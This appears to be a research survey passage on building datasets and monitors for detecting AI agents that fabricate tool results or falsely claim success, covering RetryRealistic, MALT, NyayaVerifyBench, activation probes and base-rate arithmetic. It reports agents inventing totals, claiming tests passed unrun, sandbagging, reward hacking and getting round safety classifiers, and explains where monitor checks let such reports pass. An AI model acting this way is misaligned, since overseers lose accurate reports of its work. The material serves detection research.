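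The results of changing the prompt fit the explanation better. An instruction never to fabricate lowered the overall rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but the rate with partial data went from 38% to 40%. An agent that hasn't noticed the missing rows doesn't know there is anything to disclose. These runs are therefore doubtful positives for a lie detector, because the model may well internally represent its answer as true.

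### Judging behaviour and judging answers

Kaynar and colleagues had also tried asking LLM judges to sort runs by what the agent did wrong, with categories such as retry loop, drift from the goal and fabrication. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same category on only 67% of 216 runs, with a kappa of 0.58. When they compared the final answers on those runs with the truth, the two judges agreed on 94%, with a kappa of 0.91.

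Comparing an answer with a known value takes little interpretation. Labeling a whole run takes more, because one run can contain a loop, some drift and an invented number. Dataset builders who have the true answers should therefore use them. The high kappa shows that the judges were consistent, but it doesn't show that every wrong answer is a fabrication.

### A total from half the rows

In the study's example, the agent has to add up revenue, but the fault truncates the read, returning only half the rows and no error. The agent sums them and reports "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the true total is $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues label the run a fabrication because the agent asserted a wrong result as fact.

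Checking the figure against the log gives the opposite label. The log contains the rows the agent received, those rows add up to 32,000, and summing them is a permitted operation. The figure is therefore false but supported, as was the report of passing tests from the agent whose command had tested a cached copy. Under the definition used here, the agent that reported the total made an honest error.

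The words "across all rows" are a separate claim. If the agent asked for the whole file and got a normal response, it had reason to think it had every row. But if an earlier call had returned a row count twice the number of rows the agent later received, the log would contradict "all rows", and the report would contain a fabrication even though the sum is right. The label therefore depends on whether any sign of the truncation reached the agent before it wrote the report.

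### How the total passes the monitor

Alongside the test bed, Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor, a second model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) that watches the agent. Once an error has appeared, the monitor reviews every step and can send the agent a correction. When the agent submits its answer, the monitor applies up to four checks:

- Grounding: code extracts the main values and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool output.
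- Restatement: if the answer contains no value that code can check, the agent has to state its result again.
- Recomputation: for sums, averages and counts, code repeats the calculation on the rows the agent retrieved and rejects a mismatch.
- Drift: a language model decides whether the answer addresses a different question from the one in the task.

The truncated read produces no error, so the step-by-step review never starts. Recomputation adds up the same half of the rows and gets 32,000, which matches the answer. It runs before the grounding check can reject anything, because a correct total need not appear in any single tool output. The prompt for the drift check says that the numbers are already verified and that the model should not judge fabrication. The answer passes this check because it addresses the question.

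With the monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% on partial data. With the code checks but no drift check, the rate on partial data was 40.7%, which is no improvement. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 monitored runs with partial data.

The code checks whether an answer is supported and the grader checks whether it is true, so a better checker of the same kind wouldn't eliminate the gap. If a second file really did contain only those rows, an agent that read it would produce the same transcript, word for word, and its answer would be correct. A detector given only the transcript has to give both runs the same score, so it can't match truth-based labels for both.

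The grounding check rejects an answer only if none of the main values appears in the outputs, so a report with one genuine figure and one invented figure can pass.

### When the evidence reached the agent

A dataset builder can avoid this problem by recording what the agent had seen when it made each claim. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this for four kinds of fault in τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. For every run, it identifies the step at which the agent had enough evidence to refute the false information and the step at which the agent first used the affected fact.

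In one kind of fault, an airline tool reports that it has changed a reservation when it has not. The agent can discover this by looking up the reservation again. The agent relied on the false confirmation in 101 of the 141 usable runs in the main set. In 17 of those 101 runs, it had already received evidence that the confirmation was false. In 27 it received that evidence only afterwards, and in 57 it never did.

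A grader who knew the true state of the reservation would mark all 101 as wrong. The agent relied on the confirmation after seeing evidence against it only in the 17. In the 27, the agent's first statement to the customer or first action was reasonable at the time. At the end, the agent no longer stood by the false information in 26 of the 27, but still did in 14 of the 17. A labeller therefore needs the time of each claim and a note of whether the agent later withdrew it.

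The proportions also depend on small details of the test bed. When He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to look up the reservation, reliance on the false confirmation rose from 76 of the 115 paired runs to all of them, and the number of runs in which the evidence came first fell from 54 to zero. The change produced more false reports, but none contradicted anything the agent had already seen.

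### Visible errors and fictitious records

Other studies disagree about how often agents fabricate after an error they can see. Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash when the tool returned an error status, under a prompt typical of deployed systems. When the status was "ok" but the data was unusable, the rate of dishonest answers was as high as 45.3%, which occurred when values were replaced by "[REDACTED]". That figure includes answers that repeat the placeholder as though it were the value.

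Truncation produced dishonest answers in only 3.5% of cases in that study, compared with 38.3% fabrication for partial data in RetryRealistic. Sethi and colleagues cut the output off before the requested value, so the agent can see that the value is missing. An agent given half a table can still compute a total from the remaining rows, which probably explains the higher rate for partial data.

In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models requests, each with a fixed record of a failed tool call, and had people label the 3,600 responses. They counted a claim as unsupported if it needed evidence the model had not received, which is close to the definition used here. Under a plain prompt, 22.8% of responses claimed a success that had not happened and 28.3% contained invented details, even though the models could see the failure. Most of these fabrications came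 from pressure in the requests. In the three models tested first, the rate of false success was 85.0% when the user demanded a choice between fixed options and close to zero when the request was neutral. The paper reports no second set of labels, so the reliability of the labels is unknown.

The two studies are therefore compatible, because fabrication was rare in both after a visible error and a neutral request. The 15.3% for denied permission in RetryRealistic could come from its longer tasks, its weaker models, or wrong answers that would also have occurred in clean runs.

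*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) reports the highest overall fabrication rate, 56.6% of 396 responses, in large part because of how it defines fabrication. Its simulated tools return a success code with empty, null, malformed or cut-off data. A reply such as "no transactions found" after an empty result counts as a fabrication, even though the empty result in the log would support it. The label can depend on a small difference in wording. An agent that says no profile data is available for a user is labelled as fabricating, while one that says it was unable to retrieve the profile is labelled as honest. The users and accounts are fictitious, so there is no true record to check either reply against.

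### Keeping the fault from becoming the label

Some planned faults never affect the agent. In 118 of the 2,100 faulted runs in RetryRealistic, the agent never made the targeted call, so nothing failed. The partial-data fault was planned for 324 runs and fired in 307, but in 84 of those it changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row to begin with. The agent therefore received degraded data in 223 runs. If every fabrication under this fault occurred in those runs, the fabrication rate among them was about 56%, compared with 38.3% across all 324.

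The injector should therefore log whether each fault fired and what it changed. An injector described in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) logs every tool call it handles. It also has a setting that passes results through unchanged, which a builder can use to produce clean runs under otherwise identical conditions. Dropping runs in which no fault fired is reasonable, but it makes the remaining sample less random. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, points out that whether a fault fires can depend on the agent's choices, and dropped 226 of 1,920 runs because no fault fired.

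Runs without a report need a separate class. Of 480 runs, Singh excluded 84 that ended in technical errors, mostly because the agent hit its step limit. Kaynar and colleagues count runs with no answer as honest failures. Neither kind of run is useful for training a detector of false reports, and merging the two datasets without accounting for this difference will produce inconsistent labels.

The larger danger is that a detector learns to recognise the fault instead of the fabrication. Suppose a builder uses the roughly 363 fabricated runs in RetryRealistic as positives and the 360 clean runs as negatives. If every planned fault fired and no clean run contains a fabrication, a rule that checks only for a fault would have an AUROC of 1. The same rule's AUROC falls to 0.59 if the negatives also include the roughly 1,737 faulted runs that ended correctly or in honest failure.

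A text classifier can exploit this without access to the injector's log, because agents comment on what goes wrong. Kraishan found that six models treated a tool result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, 58.8% of runs with a silently corrupted value, and 26.8% of runs where the call had worked. A classifier trained on a badly balanced dataset could therefore learn to treat words such as "error" and "retry" as signs of fabrication.

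Using only faulted runs creates a different shortcut. Every tool call in the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues fails, so any claim that the task succeeded is false. A detector trained on it could learn to flag "the tests pass" without checking the tool's output, and the benchmark would not reveal the mistake. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no matched cases in which the tool works.

*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how a detector can fit the planted fault too closely. It tests an agent that extracts values from datasheets, and plants failures by withholding the tools for navigating a document or cross-checking a value. The detector caught all 50 planted failures in runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its rules check only whether the agent used such tools. According to the paper, the detector will miss an agent that uses them on the wrong document.

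Even when the dataset includes clean runs and honest failures, the type of fault helps a detector guess which runs contain fabrications, since the fabrication rate in RetryRealistic ranges from 6.1% to 38.3% depending on the fault. Detectors should therefore be scored separately on each type. Within a type, a detector can still do well by spotting admissions such as "the data is unavailable", which appear in most honest failures. Spotting admissions doesn't help it tell fabrications from correct recoveries, which are also negatives, because both end in a confident value. The partial-data fault may have produced as few as about 27 correct recoveries, compared with 124 fabrications. About 128 of its 324 runs ended correctly, but in 101 runs the fault never fired or changed nothing, and those could all be among the 128.

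## On-policy, off-policy and contrastive examples

Dataset builders can break a tool during a run and let the monitored model write its own report. They can also tell a model to fabricate, train one to do it, or paste a false sentence into a finished transcript. A check against the log works the same way on all of these examples, but an activation probe may not.

### Who wrote the report, and from what input

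A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of its input and samples one. We write *p*(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the monitored model assigns to the report *y* given the input *x*. An example is on-policy if the monitored model sampled *y* from *p*(*y* | *x*), where *x* is exactly the input that the example shows. It is off-policy if *y* came from anywhere else, such as a person, a script or another model, and the example presents it as the monitored model's words. The terms come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions.

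Under this definition, whether an example is on-policy depends on both the model and the input. A run by GPT-5 is on-policy for a detector that monitors GPT-5, but it becomes off-policy if a researcher feeds the transcript to Llama and trains a probe on Llama's activations. Deleting part of the input also makes an example off-policy. If a builder instructs a model to invent test results and then removes the instruction from the transcript, the model still wrote every word of the output, but it sampled them from *p*(*y* | *x*, instruction), and the example shows only *x* as the input.

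Many transcripts mix on-policy and off-policy steps. If a dataset builder writes the first five steps and the model writes the rest, the model's steps are on-policy given those five, although the model might never have reached that point by itself.

### Five sources of fabricated examples

The table starts with the source closest to what a deployed model does unprompted and ends with the most artificial.

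| Source | Certainty of the label | Cost | Likely artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous fabrications | High with a complete log, otherwise limited by the reviewers | High, because each positive may take many runs | Traces of the search, such as the keywords that found the run |
| Runs under induced pressure, such as a broken tool or a demanding user | High with a complete log | Moderate | Error messages, or the wording of the demand |
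| Instructed fabrication | High only after checking that the model obeyed | Low | Mentions of the instruction, and exaggerated or theatrical dishonesty |
| A model trained to fabricate | High with a complete log, poor without one | High, because it takes a training run | Habits peculiar to that model |
| False statements spliced into a transcript | Exact for the inserted error | Very low | Words the model would not have chosen, and traces of editing |

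Whether models instructed to fabricate or models trained to fabricate are closer to on-policy is debatable. A trained model fabricates without an instruction in its prompt, but it is no longer the model that users have. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) finds a similar range in public datasets of agent runs, from actual executions to trajectories that researchers generated or modified under controlled conditions.

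Without a log, labelling natural runs takes a lot of work. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, researchers had a model draft a rubric for each behaviour, edited it by hand, tried it on 100 random runs, and rewrote it after checking the cases it marked as severe. After several rounds, they asked GPT-5.6 Sol to challenge the severe cases. This last check can catch false alarms but not missed cases.

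Trained models create a different labelling problem. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studies models that deliberately underperform (sandbag), considered training a probe on both sandbagging and normal runs, produced by prompting these models. But a model that already sandbags may do so in the "normal" runs too, which would mislabel them. The paper used transcripts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead, although Llama is weaker, so even its honest attempts may look like underperformance by a stronger model. For fabrications, a complete log removes the labelling problem because it shows whether a call ran, however the model was trained.

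### How METR labelled MALT

METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains both natural and instructed examples, with 10,919 runs from 21 models and 403 tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, built it to test monitors that detect sandbagging and reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a task or its scoring in an unintended way. MALT has no fabrication labels, but a dataset builder could use the same methods to make them.

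| Group | Runs | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Natural runs with a behaviour of interest | 171 | Odd scores, keyword searches and some automated classification, then human review |
| Prompted runs | 1,505 | Instructions to the model, then human review |
| Reviewed benign runs | 1,014 | Human review |
| Presumed benign runs | 8,229 | METR neither induced nor detected any behaviour |

METR found 103 natural examples of reward hacking but none of most kinds of sandbagging, so it wrote system prompts telling a model to sandbag. The model often revealed these instructions in its reasoning, with phrases such as "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task". METR had Claude Sonnet 4 edit such phrases, changing this one to "I want to sabotage this task". It ran the same editing procedure on the reasoning in every run, including natural and benign ones, so that signs of editing would not reveal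 which runs were prompted. A check of 100 runs found no incorrect edits.

This is good practice, but the edited runs are still off-policy, because the model never wrote that it wanted to sabotage anything. All the prompted runs related to sandbagging come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which followed the instructions more reliably than the alternatives. A classifier trained on these runs and on benign runs from all 21 models could learn to recognise Claude 3.7 Sonnet's style. METR searched for natural examples using words such as "hack" and "exploit", so a classifier could learn to detect those words.

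METR estimates that 6% of the presumed benign labels, about 490 runs, are wrong. That is nearly three times the number of natural positives, so anyone who uses MALT to measure errors should use only the reviewed runs, as METR does. On those runs, the best LLM judges reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. These scores don't show whether natural examples are easier to detect than prompted ones. The reward-hacking runs are natural and the sandbagging runs mostly prompted, but the two behaviours differ too much for that comparison. Hiding the reasoning lowered the score for sandbagging and made little difference for reward hacking, so some of the evidence for sandbagging is in the reasoning, which METR edited.

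### What NyayaVerifyBench measures

The benchmark that Basu built for the receipt checker, NyayaVerifyBench, consists of spliced examples. Each scenario contains a user request, the output of simulated tools and a response. Basu started from correct responses and inserted one of six errors:

- a reference to a tool call that does not exist;
- a wrong count, such as 5 emails instead of 3;
- a wrong fact, such as a different sender;
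- an inference worded as if a tool had returned it;
- "no results found" in place of a response based on real results;
- a link to a page that the agent never fetched.

Each type appears 50 times in each of four languages, for a total of 1,200 altered scenarios. Another 600 scenarios are clean. The location of each inserted error is known, but three annotators had to classify the other claims in the responses. Their average kappa was 0.87.

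The checker detected 94.2% of invented tool calls. Basu created these errors by inserting an identifier with no matching receipt, which is exactly what the checker looks for. Spliced examples like these are a good test of whether the checker can match a reference in the text to the list of receipts, and the result shows that it usually can. But an agent can write "I ran the tests" without citing any identifier, so the 94.2% doesn't estimate how many fabrications the checker would catch in real runs. Basu acknowledges that real fabrications may differ in distribution and subtlety.

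The overall detection rate also needs checking. Basu reports that the checker caught 91% of the inserted errors and wrongly flagged 4% of clean scenarios. The detection rates for the four languages average 91%, but those for the six error types average 87%. The two averages should be equal, because every error type has the same number of scenarios in every language, and the paper does not explain the gap.

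Splicing also makes the self-consistency baseline hard to interpret. This baseline compares two of the model's answers to the same question and flags claims that differ. If both answers are new, neither contains the inserted error, and if one is the altered response, the other will usually differ from it. But a model may repeat a real fabrication in both answers, and the baseline would then miss it. Its 45% detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how well it detects a model's own errors.

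### Why probes are more sensitive than log checks

If the log contains three emails but the number in the report is five, a log checker gives the same result whether an agent miscounted or a script changed the number. A probe's result may differ between the two cases because it is based on the model's activations, which also depend on how probable the report's words were under the model.

A standard language model computes its activations at each word from the text up to that point, so a pasted sentence and a generated one give the same activations if all the text is identical. However, a model mostly samples words to which it assigns high probability, whereas a pasted sentence can contain words to which it assigns almost none. If the fabricated examples contain such words and the honest ones don't, a probe can separate them by detecting improbable words. It could score close to 1 on test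 examples made the same way and close to 0.5 on fabrications that the model writes itself.

Models can sometimes detect inserted text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models for harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and then inserted text, presented as the model's own, that supported the option it normally rejects. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on the text's position, and never flagged unaltered text. It flagged inserted reasoning more often when another model had rephrased it.

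In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in existing conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 distinguished the replaced turns from original ones with an AUROC of 0.80. The conversations came from older public datasets, so Opus had written neither version. Opus was probably detecting that a turn did not fit its context, and a probe might learn the same cue. Models almost never mentioned the replacement when asked only to continue the conversation, so a builder can't conclude from a normal continuation that the model failed to detect it.

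These experiments examined models' outputs rather than their activations, so they establish a risk but don't measure its effect on fabrication probes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which comes closer to the mechanism, finds that some models can use their recall of earlier intentions to tell their own outputs from inserted ones, though this ability is highly unreliable.

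The one direct measurement of the benefit of on-policy data shows a modest gain. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) trains a tool that interprets another model's activations. Replacing ordinary web text with reasoning generated by the studied model raised the tool's score from 0.244 to 0.274. Web pages and reasoning differ in much more than authorship, so the gain may not come entirely from using the model's own text.

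Dataset builders can test for this artefact by computing the probability the monitored model assigns to each report. If this probability alone separates fabricated from honest examples, a probe may be relying on it.

### Whose tool calls Healy and colleagues probed

In Healy and colleagues' study of tool selection, the user queries and reference calls come from a public function-calling dataset, but each model wrote the calls that its probe examined, so none were spliced in. The researchers saved the model's activations as it generated each call. The errors are therefore natural and on-policy. Each call is labelled by whether it matches the reference call, so a label can be wrong if the reference is wrong or if the comparison fails to recognise two differently written calls as equivalent.

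*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) trains its probe on recorded trajectories from another public dataset. It cuts each trajectory off before the next action and takes the label from that action. The label therefore shows whether the recorded agent used a tool next, not what the probed model would have done.

On-policy data did not give Healy and colleagues a strong detector. For hallucinated calls alone, without the averaging over both classes, the probe's results are weaker:

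| Model | Hallucinated calls | Probe precision | Probe recall | Recall of the consistency baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 587 of 2,411 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,036 of 2,411 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-7B | 333 of 2,000 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.45 |

The paper claims higher recall than the baselines on all three models. For hallucinated calls, recall was higher only on Qwen-7B, where about two out of three flags were wrong.

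Healy and colleagues set aside 20% of the data for testing, which would be about 480 calls, but their results for two of the models cover all 2,411. Either they scored the probe partly on its own training data, or they used a procedure that the paper doesn't describe.

The probe is also of little use for detecting fabrication. It takes activations from the start of the function name, the arguments and the closing bracket of a tool call. A tool bypass has no call to take activations from, and the paper does not explain how the probe would score a bypass.

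### Instruction pairs

Probe researchers often train on instruction pairs, which are off-policy but keep the answer's wording constant. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) feed a model the same factual statement twice as if it were the model's own answer, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. They train a logistic regression on the activations to predict which instruction preceded the statement.

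They also discard the activations at the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) of each statement. For a sentence about the blue whale, the probe might receive only the activations for "The blue whale is the", which come before the word that makes the sentence true or false, so it cannot learn to recognise false facts. It also cannot separate the two classes by wording, because both contain the same words.

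Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes with different settings and tested them on deceptive answers the model had generated itself. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' scores, compared with 2.7% for the model layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive. A simpler possibility is that the probes learn whatever the instructions change, which may include role-play, because the instructions serve as the training label. The probe trained with the standard instructions often flagged harmless fiction, which fits this explanation.

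An agent version could place the same sentence, "I ran the tests", after an instruction to report only completed work and after an instruction to claim work whether or not it was done. The model would not have decided to fabricate anything in either case. Natarajan and colleagues tested only conversation and question answering, and say it is unclear whether their probes would work on agents that use tools.

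### Building a contrast pair

The two examples in a contrast pair for fabrication should have the same task, model and transcript up to some point, then differ in whether the claimed call ran. The agent that corrected `dates.py` can supply such a pair. The builder saves the model's input and the files just after the agent writes its correction, then restores them and samples many continuations. In some, the agent runs the test suite, receives 42 passes and reports them. In others, it reports 42 passes without running anything. One continuation of each kind makes a pair, and both are on-policy. The number 42 doesn't reveal whether the tests ran, because the user mentioned it in the request.

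The number of samples needed depends on how often the agent fabricates. If it did so in 2% of continuations, the builder would need about 150 samples for a 95% chance of getting at least one fabrication. Removing the test call and its output from an honest run takes much less compute and leaves the closing message identical. But the claim that the tests passed then comes right after a file save, where the model may have given it a low probability, so the surprise cue returns.

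A detector can solve this single pair by checking whether the log contains a test command. A useful set therefore also needs harder cases from the same starting point:

| After correcting the file, the agent | Closing message | Label | Shortcut that fails on this run |
|---|---|---|---|
| runs nothing | "I fixed the date handling and ran the suite. All 42 tests pass." | Fabrication | Fabrications contain an error message |
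| runs the suite, and 42 tests pass | "I fixed the date handling and ran the suite. All 42 tests pass." | Honest | Confident wording means fabrication |
| runs the suite, which times out | "I fixed the date handling, but the test run timed out, so I can't confirm that the tests pass." | Honest | An error message means fabrication |
| runs nothing | "I fixed the date handling. I haven't run the tests, but this change should pass them." | Honest | A missing test call means fabrication |
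| runs the suite, and one test fails | "I fixed the date handling and ran the suite. All 42 tests pass." | Fabrication | An executed test call means honesty |

The fourth run contains a legitimate inference. Its log is identical to the first run's, so a detector can only tell the two apart by their messages. The second and fifth runs have identical messages and differ only in the test output.

If the detector is supposed to find lies, the builder also needs evidence of what the model represents as true. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) asks the probed model for its own view and uses the answers to filter the training examples, so that the probe doesn't merely learn which statements are wrong. A builder could similarly ask the agent, immediately before its final message, whether it has run the tests. If it wrongly answers yes, a final report that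 the tests were run is still a fabrication but a poor example of a lie.

### What to balance

Pairs reduce unwanted differences between fabricated and honest runs but don't remove them all.

- **Length:** A run with a test call is longer than one without. The builder can choose fabricated continuations that contain some other call, such as a search through the files.
- **Tone:** Both classes need confident and hesitant reports, including fabrications with a hedge such as "I think all the tests passed when I ran them."
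- **Error messages:** They should be equally common in both classes.
- **Task identity:** Each task should contribute the same number of fabricated and honest runs, and all of them should go into the same split. If one half of a pair is in the training data and the other in the test data, a detector that memorises tasks will give the test run the wrong label.
- **Model and editing:** Both classes need the same mix of models and the same processing.

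Formatting is easy to overlook. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, the evaluation software inserted hidden tags into messages from GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags when asked who had written the messages, and its answers changed when the researchers removed them. The researchers also found that some models claim authorship of successful coding runs more readily than of failed ones. If most fabricated runs fail and most honest runs succeed, a probe could learn to detect failure instead of fabrication.

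The builder can check the balance by training a simple classifier on these features alone. Its AUROC on unseen tasks should be close to 0.5.

### When off-policy examples are the better choice

Some kinds of fabrication are too rare to collect. At the lowest rate that Soni measured with working tools, 200 natural examples would take roughly 150,000 runs. Basu's script can quickly edit 200 responses to falsely claim that a search found nothing, and the builder knows where each error is. This is usually the best option for testing a log checker, whose verdict does not depend on who or what wrote the claim. Safety evaluations also use splicing because it can put a model into situations that it seldom reaches by itself.

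Off-policy training can work for probes too, especially when the target is a property of the text. The workshop abstract posted under the title *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* describes probes that detect conversations where significant harm is possible. Trained on synthetic data, they reached an average AUROC above 0.91 on real data. The stakes of a conversation are the same whoever wrote it. A probe for lies depends on the state of the model that writes the report, so this result is weaker support for training such a probe on text that model didn't write.

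If spliced fabrications are the only ones available, the honest examples should contain splices too. A builder who changes "3 emails" to "5 emails" in the report of one run can make the same change in both the tool output and the report of another. The second report is still supported, so the presence of an edit no longer reveals the label. Having the monitored model write the inserted sentence should also help, since Wang and colleagues found that models disowned inserted text less often when it imitated their own responses. Natural fabrications are usually too scarce to train on, so they are most valuable in the test set, where each source should be scored separately.

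## Base rates and class imbalance

The base rate is the share of runs in a population that contain a fabrication. Dataset builders raise it because a detector needs many positive examples to learn from. In ordinary use, the rate may be hundreds of times lower. Most of a detector's alarms can then be false, even though it classifies each run exactly as it did in the test.

### Published rates and their denominators

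The rate of false success depends heavily on which runs are in the denominator. Advani reports a rate of 75.8% in AppWorld, dividing the 1,425 cases of false success by the 1,879 failed runs in which the agent reported a status. Dividing by all 3,510 runs of the same two agent designs gives 40.6%. Dividing by the 2,014 runs in which the agent claimed success gives 70.8%, which is the figure that matters to a user who reads such a claim.

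The table uses whole populations of runs as denominators wherever the sources allow it.

| Population | What counts as positive | Source | Positives | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NyayaVerifyBench, spliced scenarios | An inserted error | Basu | 1,200 of 1,800 | 66.7% |
| AppWorld, two agent designs | False success | Advani | 1,425 of 3,510 | 40.6% |
| RetryRealistic, partial-data fault | A wrong or unsupported answer | Kaynar and colleagues | about 124 of 324 | 38.3% |
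| RetryRealistic, all faulted runs | A wrong or unsupported answer | Kaynar and colleagues | about 363 of 2,100 | 17.3% |
| Simulated tools, 13 models | A claimed result with no tool output | Gurram | 331 of 2,150 | 15.4% |
| τ²-bench, retail | False success | Advani | about 424 of 4,029 | 10.5% |
| τ²-bench, airline | False success | Advani | about 177 of 1,797 | 9.8% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | False success | Advani | 15 of 4,050 | 0.4% |
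| ToolFailBench, working tools | Invented data added after a tool call | Soni | varies by model | 0.13% to 2.42% |

Across all three τ²-bench domains, 616 of 9,876 runs (6.2%) are false successes. The share would be 9.9% if all the ambiguous runs were false successes too. Advani suggests that telecom has so few false successes because the simulated customer also has tools and can check whether the problem is fixed. That is plausible, but telecom is the only domain where the customer has tools, and it also differs from the others in many ways.

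A base rate depends on the agent's settings as well as the model and the tasks. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning in writing before acting, the fabrication rate in faulted runs rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, whereas telling the agents not to fabricate had lowered it. A rate measured under one system prompt may therefore be wrong for the same model under another.

Rates among failures can also be misleading about all runs. In AppWorld, false successes made up 88.2% of the labelled failures on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. Agents presumably fail easy tasks less often, so false successes could still make up a smaller share of all runs on easy tasks than on hard ones.

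A rate of zero should also be reported with the number of runs. Gurram reports zero rates for GPT-4o (50 runs) and Qwen2.5-7B (200 runs), but the 95% confidence intervals extend to 7.1% and 1.9%, respectively. The GPT-4o result is therefore compatible with a higher rate than τ²-bench's.

### Rates in real traffic

Published figures for real use differ even more, mostly because they count different things.

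| Traffic | Behaviour | How it was judged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real coding sessions | Unfaithful claims, including faulty technical explanations | One author labelled, another verified | 162 of 435 reports (37%) |
| ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 | "Calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking | A language model graded the last reply | 35.2 per 100,000 turns (0.035%) |
| Internal use of Claude Opus 5 | Attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately | Internal monitoring | Under 0.01% of completions |

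None of these figures is a rate of fabrications checked against a log. The coding figure comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, which uses a much wider definition. Anthropic's figure for Opus 5 is for a different behaviour and is useful only as an example of how rare a monitored behaviour can be.

The ChatGPT figure comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers of about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including lying about tools, according to OpenAI's summary. The sample excludes business and API customers, conversations with file attachments, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It therefore leaves out much of the traffic in which agents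 do long tasks and report on them.

The study's main purpose was to forecast such rates before a release. The researchers took real conversations up to a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and graded it. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release, but the one for calculator hacking was 1.7 per 100,000, about a twentieth of the actual rate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and name realistic tool use as a central difficulty. Forecasts of fabricated tool results may have the same problem.

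OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 applies the method to "misrepresenting work completion" and forecasts about 30% less of it than in GPT-5.5. If half of the grader's flags for GPT-5.5 were false alarms, and the number of false alarms stayed the same, a 30% fall in flags would mean a 60% fall in real cases. The card also notes that its grader for fabricated facts is less precise and that the overall rate in this category is very low, which would be expected to reduce precision.

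The same card describes a fabrication in OpenAI's internal coding traffic, in which GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when it had not. The card calls the absolute rates of misaligned behaviour in this traffic low. OpenAI's later card for GPT-6 Astra, based on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, reports about 53% fewer serious flags than for Sol and calls the prevalence "very low". These flags cover all kinds of misaligned behaviour, so they don't provide a base rate for a fabrication detector.

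Rates per turn also can't be compared directly with rates per run. If each turn had an independent 0.1% chance of containing a fabrication, 4.9% of 50-turn runs would contain at least one. Unless the base rate for the intended use has been measured, a dataset builder should report how a detector would perform at several base rates, such as 10%, 1% and 0.1%.

### From recall and false-positive rate to precision

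Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the detector's recall, and *f* its false-positive rate, which is the share of honest runs that it flags. Out of all runs, a share *br* are fabrications that the detector flags, and a share (1 − *b*)*f* are honest runs that it flags by mistake. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The same relationship is simpler in odds, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

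precision / (1 − precision) = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [*r* / *f*]

A flag therefore multiplies the odds of a fabrication by *r*/*f*. When the base rate is low, those odds may remain well below 1 even if *r*/*f* is large.

Advani reports that his decision-tree detector, set to flag 10% of τ²-bench runs, has a recall of 72% and a precision of 50%. The data contain 616 false successes and 8,146 true ones, a base rate of 7.0%. Half of the flags are wrong, so false positives make up 5% of all runs. Since true successes make up 93% of runs, the false-positive rate is 0.05 / 0.93, or 5.4%. A flag multiplies the odds that a run is a false success by about 13.

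Keeping the recall and false-positive rate fixed and changing only the base rate gives these results:

| Base rate | Where it occurs | Correct flags per 100,000 runs | False flags per 100,000 runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | NyayaVerifyBench | 48,000 | 1,800 | 96% |
| 17.3% | Faulted runs in RetryRealistic | 12,500 | 4,400 | 74% |
| 7.0% | The detector's own data | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
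| 1% | Hypothetical | 720 | 5,300 | 12% |
| 0.1% | Hypothetical | 72 | 5,400 | 1.3% |
| 0.01% | Hypothetical | 7 | 5,400 | 0.1% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, a reviewer would have to read about 5,450 flagged runs to find 72 false successes. The experts in the study by Vaghasiya and colleagues needed 11 minutes per trace, and at that pace the review would take about 1,000 hours.

The calculation is optimistic in that Advani's detector data leave out honest failures and ambiguous runs, which make up 11% of all τ²-bench runs. A deployed detector would have to score these too, and nobody has published how many it would flag.

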